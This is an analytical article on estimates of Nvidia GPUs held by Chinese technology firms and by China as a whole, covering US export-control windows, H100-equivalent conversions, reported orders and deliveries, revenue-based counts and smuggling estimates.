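# Estimates of the Nvidia GPUs held by Chinese technology firms and DeepSeek

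## Which Nvidia chips China could buy, and what counts as a stockpile

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the US government has limited which of these chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it has changed the limits repeatedly. Between changes, Chinese technology firms bought large numbers of the chips Nvidia could still legally sell them. The main buyers include TikTok's owner ByteDance, the internet and cloud companies Alibaba and Tencent, and the search company Baidu. DeepSeek, a much smaller developer whose models became famous in early 2025, also trains them on Nvidia chips.

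Almost none of these firms has published how many Nvidia GPUs it holds. The available estimates come from reporters whose sources describe orders, market analysts who count purchases, and researchers who work from Nvidia's revenue, smuggling cases or the computing power that China's models need. These estimates can differ severalfold, partly because they count different chips or count them at different stages between the order and the data centre.

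### What a data-centre GPU does

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs many simple calculations at once. Nvidia first sold GPUs for video games, but the same design suits AI models because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Data-centre GPUs are made for servers and have faster memory than gaming cards. The leading ones also have fast links to other GPUs.

Training a large model would take a single chip centuries, so developers split the work across thousands of chips, which exchange partial results throughout. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes less arithmetic per request, but it continues for as long as the model is in use and grows with the number of users. Developers therefore need fast computation, fast links between chips, and high memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. US rules have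 restricted different features at different times, and Nvidia designed each of its chips for China by cutting back whichever features were restricted at the time.

### The sale windows

The table shows when Nvidia could sell each chip to Chinese customers. The H100, Nvidia's flagship from 2022 to 2024, has no row because the US government restricted it before it reached the market.

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China | How it compares with the unrestricted chips | What closed the window |
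|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 to August 2022 | The unrestricted flagship of its generation | US licence requirement of 26 August 2022 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | An A100 with slower chip-to-chip links | US rule of October 2023 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | An H100 with slower chip-to-chip links | US rule of October 2023 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025, then under licence from August 2025 | About 15% of the H100's computing speed, with high memory bandwidth | US licence requirement of 9 April 2025, later Chinese discouragement |
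| H200 | Under licence from December 2025 | An H100 with more and faster memory | Nvidia had stopped shipping by 17 November 2026 |

The first restriction came on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, according to the company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100* (2022). *Sale of top AI chips to be halted with China per U.S* (Showers, 2022) reports that the requirement also covered future Nvidia chips, but only if they met a set level in both peak performance and chip-to-chip communication. The Commerce Department added a similar two-part test to its general rules that October.

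A chip below the limit for either computing speed or link speed was legal, so Nvidia made the A800 and then the H800 with slower links and the same computing speed. The reduction was modest, from 600 gigabytes a second on the A100 to 400 on the A800.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the test of links and judging chips on computing performance alone. Its measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400 in the new rule. This time Nvidia cut the computing speed by about 85% but kept the fast links and memory. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported concern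 that these links suited it to supercomputers.

The US government relaxed its position on the H20 in mid-2025 and granted licences in August, but Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip. Two months later a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The department had cleared about ten Chinese firms by May 2026, but in July another official described the number shipped as "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

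ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 H200s each in August 2026, the first sizeable deliveries to come to light, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, which cites the Financial Times. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants to protect its own chip industry. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China but gave no reason, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Nvidia can still sell weaker products there. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Counting those cards together with A100s or H800s would make the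 total meaningless.

### Why buyers order early

None of these rules removed chips that had already arrived. Extra chips bought before a ban became a scarce asset, and firms that had bought too few had to rent, smuggle or use worse chips. Scarcity has also held up resale prices. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

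Buyers also could not count on a notice period. The October 2023 rule was supposed to give them thirty days. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) describes how Nvidia was trying to use that time to deliver some of the chips that Chinese firms had ordered for 2024, part of a backlog worth more than $5 billion. Then on 24 October, a week after the announcement, Nvidia disclosed that the rule already applied. Buyers who waited for an official announcement were too late, so rumours of a rule were enough to make them order earlier.

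Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the three months to 27 April 2025, although the licence requirement came on 9 April. In the same quarter, it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that were meant for China and that it could no longer use. We can't tell from the revenue figure how much of the buying came from fear of a ban and how much from ordinary demand.

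This can mislead anyone estimating stockpiles. Sales in the months before a ban are a poor guide to sales in a normal year, and reports of huge orders cluster when those orders are least likely to arrive in full.

### Orders, deliveries, holdings and rented chips

News reports use "has", "bought" and "secured" for orders, deliveries, holdings and installed chips alike. An order is a request for chips, sometimes spread over several years, and a rule change can cancel it. A delivery is what the buyer receives. A holding is what the firm owns on a given date, including past deliveries and chips bought through middlemen but excluding chips it has sold or that have failed. Installed chips are those in the holding that are in a working data centre.

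The H200 best illustrates the difference between these stages, because figures for several of them became public in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put requested sales to China at 3.4 million AI chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, and US approvals at more than 879,000. The records list 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and 43,000 for Baidu, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They date from 11 May 2026, and every approval is marked "Approved, not shipped". In November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and one source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The H200 count for a firm such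 as Tencent could therefore be 75,000 if it covers chips approved for sale, or about 10,000 if it covers only chips obtained.

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under US rules a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already arrived in China. For the Chinese government, it has not yet entered the mainland. The chip is also idle there, since ByteDance and Tencent have no data centres in the city, according to Engadget, and Hong Kong cannot power the chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

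There is also some reason to doubt the figure of 600,000. Kress put licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that chips of this class sold for $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, so $2.4 billion would buy roughly 80,000 to 110,000 of them. About 300,000 of the 879,000 approvals were for AMD chips, which leaves at most about 580,000 for Nvidia. The 600,000 figure would therefore mean that nearly every licensed Nvidia chip was already in a warehouse. Nvidia may not yet have booked revenue for part of the stock, later licences may have raised the ceiling, or some chips may have come through other sellers. The anonymous sources may also be wrong. Nvidia's revenue is the more reliable number, because the company answers to its shareholders for it.

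A Chinese firm can also rent GPUs in a data centre in Malaysia or the United States without importing or owning them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed attempt at a national count, includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that it associates with ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Such chips should be counted among those ByteDance can use, not those it owns. Renting within China can also cause double counting, if one analyst assigns a chip to the cloud company that bought it and another to the customer that uses it.

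Until recently, US rules did little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each, which is a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so estimates of rented computing from before the rule may soon be out of date.

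Reported GPU counts are easy to misread. A typical server of this period holds eight GPUs, so confusing servers with chips produces an eightfold error. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million GPUs of its newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI points out that he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each package, so the number of chips in the usual sense was three million. The name "Hopper" is also ambiguous because it covers the H100, H200, H800 and H20. A report that a firm has 10,000 Hopper chips could mean 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips of 2023 or 10,000 chips with a seventh of their speed.

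### The H100-equivalent

To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, usually written H100e. ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI, takes a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second and divides it by the H100's. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low-precision format that AI models tolerate well.) The published speeds give these ratios:

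| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed, trillion operations a second | H100e | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 624 | 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.315 | up to 2.0 |
| H100, H800 | 1,979 | 1 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 296 | 296 ÷ 1,979 = 0.15 | 4.0 |

Nvidia's brochures often list speeds twice as high, which assume that a chip can skip half the numbers in a table because they are zero. The ratio between two chips' speeds stays the same as long as both speeds are measured the same way.

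A firm with 20,000 A800s, 10,000 H800s and 70,000 H20s could accurately be reported in a headline as owning 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its total would be under 27,000 H100e, made up of 6,300 from the A800s, 10,000 from the H800s and about 10,500 from the H20s. For rented Blackwell chips, the H100e figure is higher than the chip count, as ChinaTalk counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100e.

The conversion is based only on arithmetic speed, so an H800 and an H100 each count as 1. The H800 differs from the H100 in its slower links between chips, which make it somewhat less useful in a large training run. The conversion also leaves out software and memory capacity.

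This affects the H20 most. To generate each new piece of text, chips must read the model's parameters from memory but do fairly little arithmetic on each one, so memory bandwidth often limits their speed. An H20 has about a fifth more memory bandwidth than an H100, so by that measure the 70,000 H20s in the example would be worth some 84,000 H100s, not 10,500. Neither number is right for all work, because arithmetic speed matters more when a chip reads long prompts or handles many users at once. ChinaTalk judges the H20 to be arguably better than the H100 at serving finished models, and says H100e is better suited to measuring training capacity. The H20 was the main Nvidia chip on legal sale in China from early 2024 until April 2025, so a total in H100e can greatly understate a Chinese firm's inference capacity.

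## What ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are reported to have bought

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance already had 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. Figures for how many chips one of the four firms owned on a known date are very rare. Most of the other figures are for orders or spending, or are an analyst's estimate of a year's purchases, and several of the largest orders never arrived in full.

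### The 2023 orders

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had together ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, due in 2023, and another $4 billion of GPUs due in 2024, according to the summary of the newspaper's main story in Inquirer Technology's *China’s internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). Qian's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (2023) attributes the $4 billion figure to two people close to Nvidia. Nvidia itself said only that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead.

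The first order works out at $10,000 per A800. Data Center Dynamics puts ByteDance's share of the 2024 orders at almost 70,000 A800s for about $700 million, which is roughly the same price per chip. The 100,000 A800s due in 2023 provide about 31,500 H100e of computing power, divided among four firms.

The remaining $4 billion is harder to convert into a chip count because the published accounts do not break it down by model. It would buy 400,000 A800s at $10,000 each (126,000 H100e) or 160,000 H800s at $25,000 each (160,000 H100e). The chip count differs by a factor of 2.5 between the two cases but the computing power by only about a quarter, so the dollar figure is more useful here than the chip count.

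The October 2023 rule stopped shipments of A800s and H800s regardless of when they were ordered. Buyers had some reason to think these orders were safe, because experts had told Qian's outlet, Yicai, in August that new export controls generally don't affect confirmed orders.

According to Lim, The Wall Street Journal then reported that Nvidia had completed its 2023 deliveries to China, so the 100,000 A800s probably arrived. Orders worth more than $5 billion for 2024 were at risk, and the Journal named Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu among the buyers. Nobody has published how many of those chips Nvidia shipped early. Nvidia said at the time that it was working to allocate its advanced chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere. In November it warned that sales to China and similar destinations would "decline significantly", as King reported in *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations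 like China* (2023).

The Financial Times's $4 billion and the Journal's $5 billion most likely describe the same backlog a few months apart, so adding them would be a mistake. ByteDance's 70,000 A800s were part of that backlog and should not count towards the company's holdings without evidence of early delivery.

Another claim from the same year would make ByteDance's stock far larger. The Chinese publication Jitwei reported that ByteDance alone had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs in 2023, or around 100,000 A100s and H800s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023). The article says it was unclear whether Nvidia had delivered the chips or only taken the order, and that H800 production had begun only in March.

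A bigger problem is that $1 billion for 100,000 chips is $10,000 each, which is about right for an A800 but far too little for an H800. Epoch AI estimates that chips of the H800's class cost $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, and heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* assumes $30,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024. At a cautious $25,000 per H800 and $10,000 per A100, 50,000 of each would cost $1.75 billion, and $1 billion spent entirely on H800s would buy 40,000. Even if A100s cost only $8,000, no more than about 12,000 of the 100,000 chips could be H800s.

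The dates don't fit either. The claim is about purchases in 2023, but ByteDance would have had to order the A100s before the August 2022 restriction. The claim also conflicts with the Financial Times's figure of 10,000 GPUs already held. Jitwei's two numbers, $1 billion and 100,000 chips, match those the Financial Times gave for all four firms together, so perhaps someone credited ByteDance with the whole group's order. Whatever the explanation, the claim is not reliable enough to use in an estimate.

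Counts of orders placed with Nvidia also miss chips that the firms bought from other sellers. A planner at a leading Chinese technology company said in August 2023 that the company had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices for A100s, H100s and their China versions, and had bought up scattered stock from small distributors. The Chinese magazine Caijing published the account, which ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarises. At such markups, a given sum bought fewer chips than the official prices imply.

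### Omdia's estimate for 2024

Omdia, a market-research company, estimated in December 2024 that ByteDance and Tencent had each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year. This estimate, the most quoted for any of these firms, made them Nvidia's largest customers after Microsoft (Confino, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, 2024). Nvidia declined to comment.

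Omdia bases its estimates on companies' disclosed capital spending, server shipments and what it calls supply chain intelligence, according to the Financial Times text reproduced by Today in the Markets. ByteDance is not listed and does not disclose its capital spending, which would indicate how much it could have bought. Omdia's estimate for the company must therefore rest mainly on the other two inputs, which outsiders cannot check. The estimate for Tencent is somewhat better founded because Tencent does disclose its capital spending.

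It is also unclear whether Omdia counted orders or deliveries. The Financial Times writes that the two Chinese firms "ordered" their chips, while Amazon and Google "bought" theirs. Data Center Dynamics makes a similar distinction between the Chinese firms and Meta, but Confino writes that the Chinese firms "purchased" their chips. The choice of verb may just be a journalist avoiding repetition, but the difference between orders and deliveries could be large when the supplier might soon lose its licence to sell the chips.

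Reports differ on which models made up the 460,000 chips. The Financial Times wrote that the total included the H20, so it may also have included other models. Heise online names the H800 and the H20. TMTPost's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) describes the chips as H100s and H200s, which would put each firm on a par with Meta. Nvidia could not legally sell the H100 or H200 to China in 2024, and could no longer sell the H800 there, so most of the chips were very probably H20s.

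If all of them were, each firm gained 230,000 × 0.15, or about 34,000 H100e. The table uses the same conversion for the other buyers and assumes that the American firms bought only H100s and H200s.

| Buyer | Omdia's estimate of chips, 2024 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | 230,000 | about 34,000 if all H20s |
| Tencent | 230,000 | about 34,000 if all H20s |
| Meta | 224,000 | 224,000 |
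| xAI and Tesla | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 169,000 |

ByteDance and Tencent rank just ahead of Meta by chip count, but Meta gained about six and a half times as much computing speed as either of them, which puts both at the bottom of the table by that measure. Even if 10,000 of a firm's 230,000 chips were faster H800s left over from the previous year's orders, its total would rise only to about 43,000 H100e. In memory bandwidth, however, 230,000 H20s equal about 275,000 H100s, so the two firms may have kept pace with Meta in capacity for generating text.

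Omdia's figure of 230,000 is hard to reconcile with a forecast from TrendForce, another market-research firm. TrendForce expected ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together to take less than 4% of shipments in 2024, down from about 6.3% in 2023, according to the copy published by TechPowerUp. For Omdia's 460,000 chips to fit within 4%, the world total would have to exceed 11.5 million, more than six times what Omdia counted for all the buyers in the table. The two firms may not have been measuring the same thing. Omdia's estimate deserves more weight because Omdia had most of the year's evidence, while TrendForce made its forecast before the year began, when it was hard to know how many H20s Chinese customers would want.

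Caijing's estimate that China added about 700,000 H20s in 2024 provides a second check. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number above one million, which Caijing said most people in the Chinese industry did not believe. If Caijing's figure is right, ByteDance and Tencent took about two thirds of the country's H20s, leaving 240,000 for Alibaba, Baidu and everyone else. That share is large but possible. Fortune (2025) reported that Tencent increased its purchases of AI chips in the last quarter of 2024.

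Alibaba and Baidu do not appear in the press accounts of Omdia's estimate, and Caijing did not count their chips separately. It used capital spending instead, reasoning that technology companies' capital spending goes mostly to chips and land for data centres. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 50.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, more than double the year before, and Caijing projected over 130 billion yuan for the full year.

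Caijing's total for capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu is about $18 billion. Nvidia's sales of all products to all customers in China, including ByteDance, came to $17 billion in the twelve months to 26 January 2025. Unless the three firms got a great many chips through sellers elsewhere, much of their capital spending must have gone on other things. The total shows that they were building quickly, but it can't be converted into a number of GPUs for Alibaba or Baidu.

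### The rush for H20s in 2025

By early 2025 Chinese firms expected the US government to restrict the H20 as well. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies placed at least $16 billion in H20 orders in the first three months of the year, two people with direct knowledge of the transactions told The Information. That is nearly as much as Nvidia sold in China in all of 2024.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April. Even if all those chips went towards the $16 billion of new orders, Nvidia had filled only 29% of the orders before the licence requirement, leaving $11.4 billion outstanding. Counting the full $16 billion as purchases would therefore greatly overstate deliveries.

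Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-off in the same quarter does not account for the rest. It reflects what the stock and supplies cost Nvidia, and customers would have paid more for the finished chips. Nvidia may also never have started making many of the chips on order.

Few of the outstanding orders can have gone through later, because Nvidia still did not know in August whether it could sell to China, as Gordon reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (2025), and by then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”* gives a vaguer but better description of what the firms had. It reported in May that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had stockpiled "billions of dollars' worth" of H20s, which agrees with Nvidia's sales.

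In 2025 Nvidia released the RTX6000D, a chip designed for legal sale in China and meant mainly for inference, at about 50,000 yuan. Some large technology companies decided not to order it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*. Tests of samples found it slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the US bans from China but that grey-market dealers were selling for less than half the RTX6000D's price.

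ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's total H20 sales in the quarter when the window for selling them closed, so ByteDance almost certainly did not spend it all on H20s for its data centres in mainland China.

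The $12 billion may include spending on chips installed abroad, where ByteDance uses a lot of computing capacity. It may also cover complete servers, cards from resellers, or deposits on H20s that were never delivered. Each possibility implies a different number of chips in ByteDance's possession, and the report does not contain enough detail to choose between them. Dividing $12 billion by the price of an H20 would therefore not give a reliable count of the chips ByteDance owns.

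### What Tencent told its investors

Of the four firms, Tencent has said the most about its reserves. On 15 November 2023, four weeks after the US government announced its new rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had "one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China". Toh reports in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* that Lau said Tencent had been the first to order the H800. The Jakarta Post (2023) quoted him as saying the stock would be enough to develop Tencent's Hunyuan model "for at least a couple more generations".

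Lau gave almost the same answer eighteen months later, after the H20 restriction. Nikkei Asia reported that in May 2025 he said Tencent had enough high-end chips to train its models "for a few more generations". In August he told analysts that it had enough for training and for upgrading its existing models, according to *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models* (Li, 2025).

Training does not use chips up, so the stock had not shrunk. A "generation" of models has no fixed size, and Lau said in May that Tencent was getting good results with smaller clusters. His statements indicate that Tencent had enough chips for the training it planned, but not how many it had. A company with either 20,000 or 60,000 H800s could have made the same statements.

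Tencent also had a motive to reassure shareholders, who were worried about the export rules, but misleading them would be risky for a listed company, and Lau volunteered some bad news. He said in 2023 that the restrictions would eventually hurt Tencent's cloud business. By May 2025 the company had given renting out GPUs a lower priority than using them for advertising, content recommendation and its own models. In November 2025 he said that Tencent had enough GPUs for internal use but that its cloud revenue would be growing faster without the chip shortage, according to NetEase. He was therefore describing the supply as enough for Tencent's own needs after it had turned some customers away.

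### Deliveries and orders in 2026

ByteDance began 2026 planning to spend 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) on H200s, according to the South China Morning Post report. At $22,000 to $30,000 each, that budget would cover roughly 470,000 to 640,000 chips. The US government's records show approval for 75,000, though TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) gives a ceiling of 100,000 per firm. ByteDance had received about 10,000 by August, around 2% of the number that budget would cover.

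ByteDance's 10,000 H200s have the computing speed of about 67,000 H20s, as do the 10,000 that Tencent received. Each batch has nearly 30% of the computing speed that Omdia's estimate implies for 2024, if the chips in that estimate were all H20s. However, the Chinese government told the companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, where the companies have struggled to use them.

Chinese firms have turned to weaker hardware because data-centre chips are so hard to get. In October the Financial Times, citing industry insiders, reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than one million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs in a single year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. This figure describes purchases rather than requests, but it covers the whole industry and does not give the share of any of the four firms.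 It also mixes cards of very different speeds, so it has no single equivalent in H100e.

The largest order came a week later. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for more than three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards. According to one source, Nvidia had indicated that it could make no more than three million of the cards for the entire world in 2027, less than half the number Chinese customers had ordered.

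Another source said that Nvidia had told its partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had requested. For the three firms, that means 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth about $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion instead of $35 billion. If the supplier is going to ration the cards, a buyer risks little by ordering too many and may get a bigger share. The orders may therefore exceed even what the firms want.

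In November Bloomberg reported a much lower figure, only tens of thousands of cards, or roughly 1% of the orders, due over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Both estimates can be right because they cover different periods. One of the main buyers projected internally that deliveries could reach 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). If that projection is for all Chinese customers, it is about 12% of the six million, slightly above the top of Reuters's range. Nvidia did not confirm any of these quantities. On Bloomberg's schedule, Chinese buyers will have received only a few thousand cards by the end of 2026.

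## National totals from Nvidia's sales, smuggling cases and computing demand

The four companies cannot own more Nvidia chips than all of China has obtained, so a national total is a useful check on the company estimates. Researchers have estimated that total from Nvidia's revenue, smuggling cases and the amount of computing that Chinese AI services need. The revenue estimate is by far the most reliable, but it covers only legal sales.

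### Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the price of a chip

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It starts with Nvidia's reported compute revenue, which excludes networking equipment, and subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia told investors each quarter, and divides each model's revenue by a range of likely prices. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and uses the spread of the results to calculate the 90% interval.

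Nvidia had $102.3 billion of compute revenue in the twelve months to January 2025, or about $99 billion after subtracting 3% for software. Epoch AI attributes about 13% of that, or $12.9 billion, to the H20. At its central price of $12,200 per chip, that is 1.06 million chips. Its price range of $10,000 to $15,000 gives a range of 860,000 to 1.29 million chips.

The published figure for calendar 2024 is a little lower, at 963,000 H20s, mostly because it excludes January 2025. Epoch AI estimates another 533,000 for 2025. In total, Nvidia sold about $18 billion of H20s. At roughly $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 224,000 H100s. About $500 million of H20s went to a customer outside China, so the total for China is perhaps 3% too high.

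Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million, errors of about 7% and 15%. Huang's figures support Epoch AI's method, but they exclude China, so they don't confirm the Chinese counts.

Caijing's estimate for China is lower, at 700,000 H20s in 2024. At that volume, $12.9 billion of revenue would work out to more than $18,000 per chip, above the $12,000 to $15,000 that Reuters reported. A figure close to one million fits the revenue and reported prices better.

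ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to total all the chips that Chinese customers bought legally from foreign companies:

| Chip | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| All | about 1.97 million | just over 460,000 |

The 90% interval for the total runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. It predates the H200 deliveries of 2026.

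The A100 figure is the weakest. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of all A100s before the August 2022 restriction. Its quarterly data begin in 2022 and put worldwide A100 sales at about 589,000 for the first nine months of that year, so China would have bought 59,000 to 118,000 of them. The other 80,000 or more in ChinaTalk's figure must have been sold in 2020 and 2021, for which there is no quarterly count. Because A100s are slow by current standards, halving the A100 figure would lower the legal total by only 7%.

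The split between A800s and H800s is also uncertain. Nvidia never published revenue for either chip, so Epoch AI inferred the numbers from Nvidia's sales in China while both were legal. If Nvidia sold 20,000 more A800s than estimated, at about $12,000 each, they would account for $240 million of those sales, leaving 8,000 fewer H800s at $30,000 each. The chip count would rise by 12,000, but total computing power would fall by less than 2,000 H100e.

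IDC, a market-research company, counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. That is four times Epoch AI's count of H20s, most likely because IDC included cheaper cards that Epoch AI leaves out. At H20 prices, 2.2 million cards would have cost about $25 billion, but Nvidia earned $17 billion in China from all its products the year before, when it could sell the H20 for nearly all of the year.

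Even an accurate count of Nvidia's sales would not show how many GPUs Chinese firms hold. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server assembler. Epoch AI warns that installing the chips can take weeks or months more. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out.

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's China revenue does not include restricted chips smuggled into the country, because Nvidia sold them to customers elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to estimate how many there are from criminal charges and investigative reporting.

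Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate, which covered 2024. ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined the CNAS approach with a database of alleged cases. The table gives each estimate in H100e, with its 90% interval in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
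|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS's estimate of about 140,000 chips but counted each chip as one H100e. About a third of the chips were A100s, which are each worth less than a third of an H100. ChinaTalk's total is therefore nearly 40,000 H100e too high on its own assumptions.

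The alleged smuggling cases in Epoch AI's database add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for roughly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 or so went.

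Epoch AI lowers the total from alleged smuggling cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment accounts for most of the range. Epoch AI's median estimate from this evidence is 530,000 H100e, which assumes that about 25% of smuggled chips are detected. This implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million H100e if only 10% of smuggled chips were detected, or about 165,000 if 80% were.

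Nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose its central value partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. The text of its report gives the range as 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives it as 10% to 60%. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than either crime because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. It may also be harder to detect because buying the chips is legal once they are in China.

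Its other approach multiplies the number of sellers in China that reporters have found by the volume each might handle. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate of 660,000 blends the two approaches.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work, so the overlap between the three estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent. New smuggling cases can also change the results substantially. The Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

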